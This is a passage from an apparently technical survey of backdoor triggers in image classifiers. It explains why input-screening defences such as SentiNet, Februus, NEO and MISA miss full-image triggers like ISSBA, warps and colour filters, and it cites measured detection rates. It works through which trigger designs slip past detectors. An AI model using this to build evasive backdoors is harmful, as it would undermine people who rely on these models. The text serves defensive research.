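Take the 16-cell example again, where the trigger adds 10 to the target class in every cell and the picture shows a dog that fills four cells, with 24 in each. Suppose SentiNet pastes part of this picture onto a clean one whose own class has 6 in every cell. Each score is still an average over 16 cells:

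| Region pasted | Target class | Clean picture's own class | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 background cell | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| The 4 cells with the dog | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 7 background cells | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| All 16 cells | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A single cell carries too little of the trigger to change the prediction. Pasting the dog changes the prediction to "dog", but SentiNet counts only changes to the target class. Seven background cells are enough to produce the target class, but they cover 44% of the clean picture.

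At that size, SentiNet's control for large regions makes the trigger harder to detect. An inert pattern that hides almost half of each picture lowers the classifier's confidence, so the pasted region resembles the large harmless regions that SentiNet is supposed to ignore. Pasting all 16 cells changes every prediction to the target class, but the inert pattern also covers the whole picture, so the change is no longer evidence of a trigger.

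The trimming step, which subtracts the heatmaps of other classes, could make the localization worse. If the mask covers the dog, subtracting the map for "dog" leaves only scraps of background, as in the first row of the table. With a colour filter, SentiNet may not find a useful second class. It classifies segments of the picture separately, and every segment has the same tint, so the network may assign most of them to the target class.

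The table also depends on the assumption that a piece of the trigger still works in a new picture. This is plausible for a colour filter, less so for a warp, and doubtful for ISSBA, since most of its residuals on ImageNet worked only on the picture they were made for. That result doesn't directly predict how ISSBA would fare against SentiNet, because Li and colleagues added only the residual to other pictures, while SentiNet pastes it together with the pixels it was made for. Still, a small piece probably contains only part of the hidden message.

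### A detection rate of zero

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested SentiNet on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, half of them with ISSBA triggers, and it detected none of the triggered ones. They had re-implemented SentiNet from its paper to compare it with Beatrix, the detector they were proposing.

Two other tests used German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with 4,000 pictures from each dataset, again half of them triggered. One test used fixed trigger patterns from earlier defence papers, and the other used the input-aware dynamic attack, which Nguyen and Tran had published before WaNet. In that attack, a network generates a different trigger for each picture.

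| Trigger | Dataset | Caught by SentiNet | SentiNet's precision | Caught by Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | German signs | 91.5% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Fixed patterns | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Input-aware | German signs | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| ISSBA | ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |

The results for fixed patterns show that the re-implementation basically works. Its detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that were correct) together imply that it flagged about 3% to 4% of the clean pictures.

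According to Ma and colleagues, input-aware triggers occupy separate parts of the picture, so they are scattered but don't necessarily cover all of it. Attack success was 99.7% on the signs and 99.4% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 99.2% and 93.9%, compared with 99.1% and 94.5% for networks without a backdoor. SentiNet caught none of the triggered pictures, so using it would have left attack success unchanged. Transplanting had little chance of working, because when a picture carried a trigger made for a different picture, the networks still gave the right class 96.1% of the time on the signs and 88.6% on CIFAR-10.

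For ISSBA, Ma and colleagues give no attack success or clean accuracy alongside the SentiNet result.

An exact zero is odd, though, because a detector that couldn't tell triggered pictures from clean ones should flag both at the same rate, about 30 or 40 in every 1,000. The second row of the 16-cell table suggests an explanation. When SentiNet examines a clean picture of a dog, it pastes the dog onto other pictures, and some of them are then classified as "dog". This matches the original prediction, so SentiNet counts it as suspicious. When the dog picture carries a trigger, the pasted dog still produces "dog", but SentiNet is now counting changes to the target class, so a triggered picture might look less suspicious than a clean one. Ma and colleagues don't discuss this. Their figures also don't show how many clean pictures SentiNet flagged in these tests, because a precision of zero could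 mean that all its alarms were false or that it raised none.

It is also unclear how closely Ma and colleagues' version of SentiNet follows the original. SentiNet fits its decision boundary to clean pictures, so it needs refitting for each new model, and they don't say what boundary they used or how they chose it. Their version took 0.11 seconds per traffic sign, while the original took about 2.5 seconds, mostly for selective search. Small pictures and a newer graphics card may account for much of the difference, but they also don't mention selective search in their description of SentiNet. If they left it out, that should matter less for a full-image trigger than for a sticker, because there is no compact trigger for the trimming to isolate.

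Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to two broken assumptions, that a trigger is localized and that the same trigger works in every picture. As with the heatmaps, ISSBA breaks both, so the result doesn't show which one matters more. Refool, which blends a reflection over the entire picture, and WaNet on CIFAR-10 might have helped to separate the two, but Ma and colleagues ran only Beatrix on them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 89.9% of the WaNet pictures and 99.99% of the Refool pictures.

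They also tested ISSBA only on ImageNet, because Li and colleagues had released only that version. SentiNet might do better on aligned faces, where ISSBA's residuals are almost interchangeable between images.

Beatrix's results help to explain SentiNet's. Beatrix takes the feature maps from a layer of the network and measures which ones are active in the same places. If $v_i(p)$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $p$, the basic measurement for a pair of maps is

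$$G_{ij} = \sum_p v_i(p)\,v_j(p)$$

The full table of these values is a Gram matrix. Beatrix compares it with those of a small set of clean pictures from the predicted class (30 per class in the main experiments). It also compares versions computed from activations raised to higher powers. The sum runs over all positions, so the location of the unusual activity in the picture doesn't matter. Beatrix caught 98.5% of the ISSBA pictures, so the trigger clearly left a trace in the network, but searching for a region, as SentiNet does, was the wrong way to find it.

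### Februus repairs the object and leaves the trigger

Februus has no transplant test, so it doesn't need a piece of the trigger to work in another picture. It is weak against full-image triggers because it replaces so little of the picture.

If the heatmap looks like that of a clean picture, Februus removes and repaints part of the object. The object may still be recognisable, since Februus does the same to clean pictures with little loss of accuracy. But the rest of the picture still carries the trigger, so the network will probably still predict the target class.

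Removing more of the image isn't an easy fix. The 16-cell example required replacing more than 40% of the image even with perfect repainting, and Februus's limit on lost clean accuracy rules out removing that much unless the repainting is very good.

The repainted area may not be free of the trigger either. This depends on whether the trigger is something that the GAN can continue from the surrounding pixels:

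- A colour filter tints those pixels. A patch in natural colours would not fit a tinted photograph, so a well-trained GAN should continue the tint.
- A smooth low-frequency trigger is a gradual change in brightness, which the GAN should continue in much the same way.
- A warp shifts the outlines that enter the hole. The GAN has to join them up, so the repaired outline may keep some of the bend.
- Blended noise and ISSBA's hidden message are harder to continue. The GAN has no reason to reproduce them, so the repainted patch is probably clean, but it is only a small part of the picture.

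These are predictions from Februus's design, not test results. In the covering experiment in *PASTA*, most warping attacks on ImageNet still worked, which gives a rough idea of how Februus's removal step might perform without repainting. Februus uses Grad-CAM and can remove a larger area, so its result could differ.

A failure of this kind would also be silent, because the user would receive the target class with no warning.

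### NEO can discard the right answer

NEO, the defence proposed by Udeshi and colleagues, has to find a position where its coloured square changes the predicted class. No small square does this when the trigger is spread evenly across the whole image. NEO then returns the original image, so the network's prediction does not change and NEO treats the input as clean.

The square's colour is also a problem, because NEO uses the picture's dominant colour. If a colour filter has tinted the picture, that colour is tinted too, so the square would hide part of the object and still contribute to the trigger.

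A square might sometimes disable a full-image trigger. In the *PASTA* experiment, one black patch stopped most of the warping attacks on CIFAR-10, so NEO might well find a position that changes the label there. But the pixels under the square must then pass NEO's transplant test, which on the traffic-sign model means changing the class of more than 80% of the clean pictures. A small piece of a warp or a blend is unlikely to do this, even though NEO pastes it in its original position. When the test fails, NEO goes back to the unmodified picture and its target-class label, even though the label it found with the square in place may have been correct.

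Udeshi and colleagues included this check to remove false alarms, but it can also make NEO miss a real trigger. In their explanation, a pasted piece counts as a trigger if it changes clean pictures to the class the network originally gave, whereas in their pseudocode a change to any class is enough. A conspicuous piece of an ordinary object might pass this looser test, and NEO would then check only that position in later pictures. The high threshold makes this mistake less likely.

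NEO also stays slow until it has found a trigger. When the first triggered picture arrived four fifths of the way through the stream, the search took about 82 seconds for each earlier picture on the traffic-sign model, 23 seconds for faces and 0.35 seconds for handwritten digits. Against a full-image trigger, NEO might keep running this search on every picture without detecting anything.

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO only on localized triggers, including some made of three dots or several small squares. They state that NEO isn't designed for distributed triggers, but they didn't measure its detection rate on them.

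### Measured, inferred and argued failures

The evidence for these failures varies a good deal in strength:

| Defence | Trigger | Basis | Who reported it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | ISSBA on ImageNet | Measured | Ma and colleagues | Caught 0% |
| SentiNet | Input-aware, on signs and CIFAR-10 | Measured | Ma and colleagues | Caught 0% |
| SentiNet | ISSBA on ImageNet and faces | Inferred from heatmaps | Li and colleagues | Grad-CAM missed the trigger |
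| Februus | WaNet | Inferred from heatmaps | Nguyen and Tran | Maps resembled a clean model's |
| Februus | Triggers that vary between pictures | Argued | Ma and colleagues | Trigger wouldn't work on other pictures |
| NEO | WaNet | Argued | Nguyen and Tran | Trigger isn't a patch |
| NEO | Distributed triggers | Argued | Udeshi and colleagues | Named as NEO's weakness |

None of these four papers reports a separate result for SentiNet, Februus or NEO on a full-image blend, a smooth low-frequency trigger or a colour filter. The predictions for those triggers follow from the steps above.

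Li and colleagues describe their heatmap comparison as a test of resistance to SentiNet, but it covers only SentiNet's first step. They say that SentiNet finds trigger regions by comparing the heatmaps of different pictures, whereas Chou and colleagues designed it to judge each picture separately. The comparison therefore shows that SentiNet would start from a poor region, and the measurements by Ma and colleagues are better evidence that the whole defence fails.

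The WaNet paper has a similar gap. Nguyen and Tran argue that a warp undermines both NEO and Februus, but they tested only Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning, STRIP and, in an appendix, Spectral Signatures. Of these, only STRIP checks images as they reach a deployed model. Their conclusion that WaNet models "pass all the known defense methods" goes well beyond these tests.

Their argument also describes Februus incorrectly. Februus, as Doan and colleagues describe it, never inserts a suspected trigger into clean pictures, so it doesn't matter whether the trigger works on them. NEO does run this check, but Nguyen and Tran write that both defences do, and Ma and colleagues assume the same about Februus. ISSBA should still defeat Februus, but the reason is that most of the hidden message stays in the picture.

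Every outside test here comes from people who were proposing a new attack or a rival defence, so they had some interest in seeing the older defences fail. Their results are easier to believe because they agree with the limits stated in the three defence papers. Tests by someone with no method to promote would still be useful.

### How far do results on small pictures carry over?

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and re-tested 15 of the defences. They did not re-test SentiNet, Februus or NEO, but their review shows how much a defence's results can depend on the choice of dataset.

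More than 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. (In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues make the stronger claim that 73% used only the two small datasets.) Most evaluations also used simple, visible patches as triggers, so the evidence for a backdoor defence usually comes from tests with small patches on small images.

The re-tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four network architectures and five attacks, including a blend and WaNet. The attacks poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and each defence ran at its default settings. The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time.

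On MNIST, the type of trigger (patch, blend or warp) made little difference. NAD and PDB reduced attack success to about 10–18% while keeping clean accuracy at 92–99%. On ImageNet, NAD ruined clean accuracy and PDB didn't finish within the time limit. Only Metasift did well there against all three triggers, with attack success of at most 0.7% and clean accuracy of about 71%. Metasift works before training begins, so it can't help someone who has already received a finished model.

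Of the re-tested defences, Scale-Up is the most similar to SentiNet, since it screens images before they reach a trained model. On CIFAR-100, averaged over the attacks and architectures, attack success with Scale-Up in place was 48.6% and clean accuracy was 62.2% when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the training data. At 20% poisoning, attack success was 84.3% and clean accuracy was 55.5%. Scale-Up let many triggered images through, and the backdoor still worked on them.

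These results are a reason to be cautious about SentiNet's detection rates of over 90% on fixed triggers, which were measured only on 32 × 32 pixel pictures. Its failure on triggers that vary between pictures is more convincing, because it occurred on both small pictures and ImageNet and has a clear explanation. Results can vary by chance: when Abad and colleagues repeated one sticker experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Ma and colleagues don't report how much SentiNet's results vary, but chance alone is unlikely to produce zero detections on three datasets. A flaw in the re-implementation that affects only these triggers is a more plausible worry.

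Tests on small images could make Februus and NEO look more effective than they are. In the *PASTA* experiment, covering one spot stopped nearly all of WaNet's attacks on CIFAR-100 but few on the full ImageNet set. Someone who tested Februus against WaNet only on CIFAR-100 might conclude that removing the most salient region solves the problem.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be. Februus would be especially sensitive to this, because the right amount to remove from a picture depends on the dataset. A fair test would retune that amount on clean pictures from the new task. It would also report how often the network classifies the repaired pictures correctly, because Februus could lower attack success by damaging the object until the network chose another wrong label.

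## Can a better saliency map or an optimised mask locate the trigger?

Chou and colleagues attributed SentiNet's weaker results on road signs to a coarse heatmap. Grad-CAM typically divides a picture into at most a few hundred cells, while other methods score every pixel. A better map finds stickers more reliably, but full-image triggers are harder to locate. A small part of the trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor, and removing that part can leave enough of the rest to activate it again.

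### Seven saliency methods tested on stickers

A heatmap is usually hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the network used. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) avoids this problem by using backdoors. If a yellow square makes a network label any picture as a tench (a fish), a good heatmap should highlight the square.

They backdoored 36 ImageNet classifiers built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of the networks had one target class, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. All the triggers were patches, and the largest square covered only about 7% of a 224 × 224 image.

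Four of the seven methods use gradients. Backpropagation scores each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to it, and guided backpropagation does the same but passes back only positive gradients. Grad-CAM also produces a map from gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation to make it sharper. The other three change the image and observe the output. Occlusion slides a cover across the image, feature ablation alters groups of pixels together, and LIME hides different combinations of segments and fits a simple linear model to the results.

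For each network, Lin and colleagues drew a box around the hottest area of the saliency map for each of 100 pictures. They measured the overlap between the box and the trigger by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. They also replaced everything in the box with the original clean pixels and counted how often the network then returned the true class.

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies three flaws in this scoring. The scoring took absolute values of the gradients for some methods but not others. Its fixed threshold can keep a large part of one map and almost nothing of another. It also draws a box around the hot pixels, which can be far larger than the pixels themselves when they are few and scattered. The paper's own version keeps as many of the hottest pixels as the trigger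 contains and compares those directly with the trigger. Both versions were tested on eight ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs, again with small patches.

| Method | Overlap, ImageNet | True class restored, ImageNet | Overlap, small pictures, original scoring | Overlap, small pictures, revised scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.46 | 74% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
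| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The ImageNet columns are averages over the 18 networks with a single target class, and the others are averages over the eight small-picture networks.

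Grad-CAM has the lowest overlap in every column, so its maps are a weakness. But a low overlap can mean either that the box is too big or that it misses part of the trigger. With a 20-pixel square in the corner and ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.16 because the box was much too big, but it contained the trigger, and replacing its contents restored the true class every time. With a 60-pixel square and VGG-16, the overlap was 0.22, and replacing the box's contents restored the true class only 24% of the time. Lin and colleagues explain that on VGG-16 and AlexNet the map tends to highlight a small area inside the trigger. A sharper map would shrink the oversized box, but it would help with VGG-16 only if it also highlighted more of the trigger.

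The revised scores also suggest that resolution matters less than one might expect. Backpropagation scores individual pixels but reaches an overlap of only 0.24, while occlusion and LIME score whole patches or segments and reach 0.77 and 0.96. (Grad-CAM's score of zero is slightly unfair, since a 3 × 3 sticker is smaller than one cell of its grid.) The better methods are slow because they run the network many times. Feature ablation, the slowest, took more than 75 seconds to produce one map for VGG-16.

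Even a very good map may not be enough to remove a sticker. In one AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues, backpropagation located a small trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels outside the predicted box still set off the backdoor. The test was also easier than a real defense, because it filled the box with the original clean pixels. A real defender doesn't have those and must repaint the area, as Februus does.

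Neither comparison includes full-image triggers. Ya and colleagues left them out because the correct heatmap would be the whole image, so any method that marked every pixel would get a perfect score, even on a network without a backdoor.

### Other patterns can set off the same backdoor

These comparisons assume that the network responds only to the planted trigger. Ya and colleagues tested this on networks trained with a small white square. They ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for patterns that lead to the target class, from 1,000 random starting points. Many of the patterns it found were far from the planted square and produced the target class more reliably than the square did, as measured by the training loss.

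They repeated the search with two other tools and counted how many of the effective patterns overlapped substantially with the planted square. On CIFAR-10, between 10% and 42% did, depending on the tool. On the German signs, between 83% and 90% did, but the threshold for substantial overlap was also lower. Some of these patterns may have little to do with the backdoor, since such a search can also find patterns that make a clean network misclassify images. Ya and colleagues tried to exclude these by keeping only patterns that worked nearly as well as the planted trigger.

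This makes the trigger's position a less reliable standard for judging heatmaps. A network might learn only one corner of a sticker, or some feature that the sticker shares with other patterns. A heatmap that highlighted just that corner would be right about the network but would get a low score. When Ya and colleagues used six of the newly found patterns as triggers, LIME's overlap fell from 0.88–1.00 to 0.07–0.34. The low overlap could mean either that LIME missed the patterns or that the network ignored most of each one.

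They then trained networks to stop responding to the other patterns. On both datasets, at least 83% of the remaining effective patterns overlapped with the planted square. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.73% to 78.33%, which is acceptable for a network used only to test heatmaps. LIME still ranked first and Grad-CAM last, or joint last on the German signs, so the broad ranking seems sound for patches.

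A full-image trigger covers every part of the image, but the network may use only some of it, so the gap between where the trigger is and what the network uses could be much wider than with a smaller trigger.

### The smallest pattern that keeps the prediction

*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that networks don't need the whole of a full-image trigger. Its method, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of an image that the network needs to give the same output as it does for the whole image.

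It does this by optimising a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a value between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep). The masked picture is

$$x_{cp} = x \odot m + (1-m)\odot\delta$$

where $x$ is the original picture and $\delta$ is a random colour that fills in whatever the mask hides. The method then searches for the mask that minimises

$$\|f(x) - f(x_{cp})\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\,TV(m)$$

- The first term is the difference between the network's outputs on the original and masked pictures. The output $f$ can be the class scores or the features from the last convolutional layer. The method compares whole outputs, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class.
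- The second term adds up the mask's values, so keeping more of the picture costs more. The weight $\alpha$ sets the price.
- The third term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. With its weight $\beta$, it favours smooth masks over isolated specks.

The colour $\delta$ changes at each of the 100 optimisation steps. In an earlier version, hidden pixels became black. The search could drop black pixels without changing the image, so for a black-and-white sticker it kept only the white parts.

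Huang and colleagues first applied the method to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. The mask for a clean picture was large and followed the main object, while the mask for a picture with a sticker picked out the key part of the sticker. Eight of the attacks, including a blended cartoon, a Nashville filter, a smooth trigger and a warp, changed the whole picture. The masks for these attacks were also small, but they consisted of scattered pixels away from the object. Huang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is a much simpler rule than the one needed to recognise an object, so the network learns the easiest part of the trigger and does not learn the rest.

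If a small mask preserves the output, a real network can get most of its evidence from a small part of the trigger. The 16-cell example instead assumed that every part adds equally to the score.

To check the result, Huang and colleagues kept only the part of each training trigger that the mask had selected, restored clean pixels everywhere else, and trained new networks on these images. Attack success stayed about the same, rising slightly for three triggers, including the warp.

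This is weaker support than it may seem, because the reduced triggers still covered about 40% of the picture. Any pixel with a mask value above 0.05 counted as part of the pattern, so a mask with a small total could still cover many pixels. The experiment also measured attack success on pictures with the full trigger, so it shows that 40% of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor, but not that it is enough to activate one.

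### Detection by the size of the mask

Small masks are useful for detection even if they don't show where to cut. Huang and colleagues add up the mask's values and flag a picture if the total is unusually low. During deployment, a defender can set the threshold from a small set of clean pictures, at

$$t = \mu - \gamma\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean totals and $\gamma$ controls how strict the test is.

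The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered picture looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The results are for test pictures, averaged over several network architectures, with the method applied to class scores.

| Trigger | Cognitive Distillation | Frequency detector | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 94.7% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| Blended cartoon | 93.4% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
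| Periodic stripes | 90.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Smooth low-frequency | 89.0% | 47.8% | 55.8% |
| Nashville filter | 97.3% | 67.7% | 48.3% |
| Warp | 96.1% | 96.7% | 84.6% |
| ISSBA (ImageNet subset) | 99.99% | not tested | 68.7% |

All the other rows are for CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector was at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues trained it on German signs, and it is known to transfer badly. Even so, Cognitive Distillation is the only one of the three that scores well on every trigger.

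The warp result is weak evidence about the smooth warp that Nguyen and Tran designed, because Huang and colleagues changed it. They assumed an attacker who can poison the data but can't control training, so they left out WaNet's noise mode. The original warp was then too weak, so they raised its grid from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32. On a 32 × 32 picture, that shifts every pixel in its own random direction, which is closer to scrambling the pixels slightly than to bending the picture, and the network may well have learned the resulting artefacts.

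The averages also hide large differences between networks. When Huang and colleagues screened the training pictures for the blended cartoon, the score was 99.92% with ResNet-18 but 73.66% with GoogLeNet. Because only 5% of the pictures carried a trigger, a good score can still mean many false alarms. For the warp on ResNet-18, the ROC score was 95.71%, but the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average share of alarms that are correct) was only 37%.

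An attacker might defeat the method by making the network depend on more of the trigger. Huang and colleagues tried training networks to respond evenly to all the pixels of triggered pictures. With the filter and smooth triggers, the masks grew, but attack success fell to 40% or less. These networks seem to learn by default to rely on a small part of the trigger.

### Enough to trigger, but not the only part that can

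Deleting a small pattern doesn't necessarily stop the backdoor from working, even if that pattern is enough to produce the target class.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* draws the relevant distinction.

The 2017 paper describes two games for analysing a picture. In the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest region that is sufficient to keep the class score high when everything else is removed. In the deletion game, the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. This region is necessary in the sense that the rest of the picture can't keep the score high without it. Cognitive Distillation uses a version of the preservation game.

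The two regions coincide for a sticker but can be very different for a full-image trigger. Suppose again that the picture has 16 cells, but that the network now outputs the target class whenever at least four of them carry the trigger:

| | Sticker in one cell | Trigger in all 16 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient region | 1 cell | Any 4 cells |
| Cells still triggered after deleting it | 0 | 12 |
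| Prediction after deleting it | True class | Target class |
| Smallest deletion that stops the backdoor | 1 cell | 13 cells |

Any four triggered cells are enough to activate the backdoor, so it keeps working until fewer than four remain. A defender who found the smallest sufficient region would correctly identify the image as triggered, but would still get the wrong label after removing that region, because many other sets of four would remain.

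Results on ordinary pictures may not carry over to full-image triggers. In an example from *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), keeping about 15% of a picture gave a higher class score than keeping all of it, and deleting about 20% lowered the score roughly as much as destroying the whole picture, so the sufficient and necessary regions were similar in size. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deleting the evidence for a class generally takes fewer pixels than preserving it. An object tends to have a few parts that matter a lot, whereas a full-image trigger can repeat the same evidence across the whole picture.

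Huang and colleagues state that their method looks for what to preserve, not what to delete. They don't report deleting the pattern from a triggered picture and checking whether the true class returns. A simple follow-up would be to delete it, run the search again on what remains, and see whether the search finds another small pattern.

Warp triggers mostly survived the covering test in *PASTA* on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, so the number of spare copies of the trigger evidently varies.

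### Looking inside the network

A defence can also look for the trigger in the network's internal features instead of in the picture. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, do this with attributions, which estimate how much each input value contributed to a prediction. They define them by integrated gradients:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i^b)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F^y\big(x^b + \alpha(x - x^b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

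Here $x^b$ is a baseline, such as a black picture, and $F^y$ is the network's output for the predicted class $y$. The formula averages the gradient along a gradual path from the baseline to the real picture, then multiplies that average by the change in $x_i$ from its baseline value. The values $x_i$ can be pixels or the outputs of any layer in the network. The experiments use DeepSHAP, another method that compares a picture with a baseline.

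MISA checks one layer at a time, starting with the pixels, until it reports a trigger or has checked every layer. At each layer, it first tests whether the attributions look unusual, using a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the range of normal examples from clean pictures alone. If they do, MISA takes the features whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the mean and inserts them into 100 clean pictures at that layer. It reports a trigger if more than half of these pictures change to the suspect class.

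MISA relies mostly on the transplant to tell triggered pictures from clean ones. On its own, the check for unusual attributions catches about 99% of triggered pictures but also flags about 70% of clean ones. When Kiourti and colleagues ran only the transplant on 23 traffic-sign models, MISA still caught 99.4% of triggered pictures, while false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1% of clean ones. MISA is therefore quite close to SentiNet, except that it can transplant features as well as pixels.

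Kiourti and colleagues tested it on about 400 backdoored models, trained on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10 and German signs:

| Trigger | Caught using pixels | Caught using internal layers | False alarms, pixels | False alarms, internal layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% | 2.9% | 12.1% |
| 8 × 8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% | 1.6% | 13.4% |
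| Noise over the whole picture | 85.4% | 89.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| Smooth low-frequency | 0% | 98.8% | 0% | 9.3% |

The pixel results are the most direct evidence that Grad-CAM's coarseness is not the only problem. Pixel attributions have the full resolution of the picture, and they help with stickers. On one traffic-sign model with a square trigger, MISA caught every triggered picture, while a version that used Grad-CAM and skipped the first check caught 70.7%. But the same pixel attributions caught almost none of the filters and none of the smooth triggers.

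The noise trigger gives a different result, which supports the argument that part of a trigger can be enough. MISA transplants at most a fifth of the values, because no more than a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean. For 85.4% of pictures with the noise trigger, transplanting these values changed most of the clean pictures to the target class. Unlike the retraining experiment by Huang and colleagues, this tests a reduced trigger on a network that has already learned the full one.

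Cognitive Distillation finds small patterns for filters and smooth triggers, yet MISA can't transplant them as pixels. The difference in background probably explains much of this. Cognitive Distillation shows the network a few pixels against a plain colour, with nothing else to recognise, while MISA puts them into a real picture with its own object and normal colours. A pattern can be sufficient on a plain background but too weak to override another picture.

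Internal layers work better for these triggers, presumably because one feature there can represent a tint or a gradual ripple across many pixels. The results depend heavily on which layer is checked. On the traffic-sign models, checking layer 12 caught 98.9% of triggered pictures, while checking layer 20 caught only 0.2%. Checking every layer avoids the choice, but each check is another chance for a false alarm, and MISA flagged nearly one clean traffic sign in five. It also took between 0.09 and 0.29 seconds per picture, about 91 times as long as the classifier alone.

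MISA's alarm identifies the internal features responsible, but when the trigger is a filter, those features don't correspond to an area that Februus could repaint. All of these methods also depend on the network's responses, and Lin and colleagues point out that whoever trains a model can train it to give misleading explanations.

### Mapping frequencies instead of pixels

A smooth ripple covers the whole picture but can occupy only a few frequencies, so a saliency map with one score per frequency might locate it.

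The calculation is simple because the discrete cosine transform is linear. Let $\Delta x_n$ be the trigger's change to pixel $n$, $\Delta c_k$ its change to the strength of wave $k$, and $y$ the target class's score. The change in the score is then approximately

$$\sum_n \Delta x_n\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_n} = \sum_k \Delta c_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial c_k}$$

Both sides add up the same evidence, but they divide it differently. Take the earlier row of eight pixels, in which the trigger raised the second wave by 10, and suppose that the network's score depends only on how much of that wave the row contains. The evidence is divided among the pixels like this:

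| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the evidence | 24% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 17% | 24% |

A pixel map would show high values at both ends and low values in the middle, with no clear place to draw a boundary. A frequency map would assign all of the evidence to the second wave. *BackdoorBench* includes a frequency map, but that doesn't show that a defender could use one to remove a trigger.

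The calculation also uses the trigger's changes, which a defender can't measure without a clean copy of the picture. The alternative is to compare the picture with typical ones. This should be easier at high frequencies, where natural pictures have little content, than at low frequencies, where a strong wave might be the shading of the sky.

A uniform colour shift would also be compact, since it changes only the average level of each colour channel. Cognitive Distillation can't isolate this shift because its mask applies the same value to all three channels at each pixel. Even if a map could highlight the average red level, the defender still wouldn't know what that level should have been. Warps and ISSBA's hidden messages are even harder to isolate, because their changes depend on the picture and needn't be concentrated in any one frequency or channel.

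## Can the trigger be neutralised without being located?

A defender who can't locate a trigger can still alter the whole image, hoping to disable the trigger while keeping the object recognisable. This method, called purification, needs no access to the network, and the defender can apply it to every image without first deciding which ones carry a trigger. Two other approaches, looking for unusual activity inside the network and repairing the network itself, also don't require locating the trigger.

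### Blurring, compressing and shrinking

The simplest purifier is a blur. Take the row of eight pixels from the earlier example and replace each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels where a neighbour is missing. Wave $k$ then keeps this share of its strength:

$$g_k = \frac{1 + 2\cos(k\pi/8)}{3}$$

The blur preserves 100% of the flat wave ($k=0$), 95% of the slow second wave ($k=1$), and 28% of the fastest wave ($k=7$), whose sign it reverses. A trigger that raised the second wave by 10 still raises it by 9.5 after the blur, and a uniform colour shift passes through unchanged. JPEG compression has a similar bias, because it normally rounds fast waves more coarsely than slow ones.

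Blurring is unreliable even against small stickers. In tests from *Mask and Restore* (2023), a one-pixel coloured trigger still had a 92.2% attack success rate after a weak blur. A strong blur cut this to 10.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 75.5%. With one of the pictorial triggers, attack success was still 71.0% after the strong blur.

ShrinkPad uses the same shrinking and padding that Jiang and colleagues tested earlier. In their test, these changes weakened some warps but left both colour triggers mostly intact.

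### Adding noise and taking it away

A stronger purifier would destroy fine detail and then restore whatever belongs in the picture. Diffusion models, a family of image generators, can do this. *DataElixir* (2023) describes their forward process, which adds noise to a picture, and their reverse process, in which a neural network restores the picture from the noise. Image generation starts from pure noise, whereas a purifier stops adding noise while the picture's main shapes are still present.

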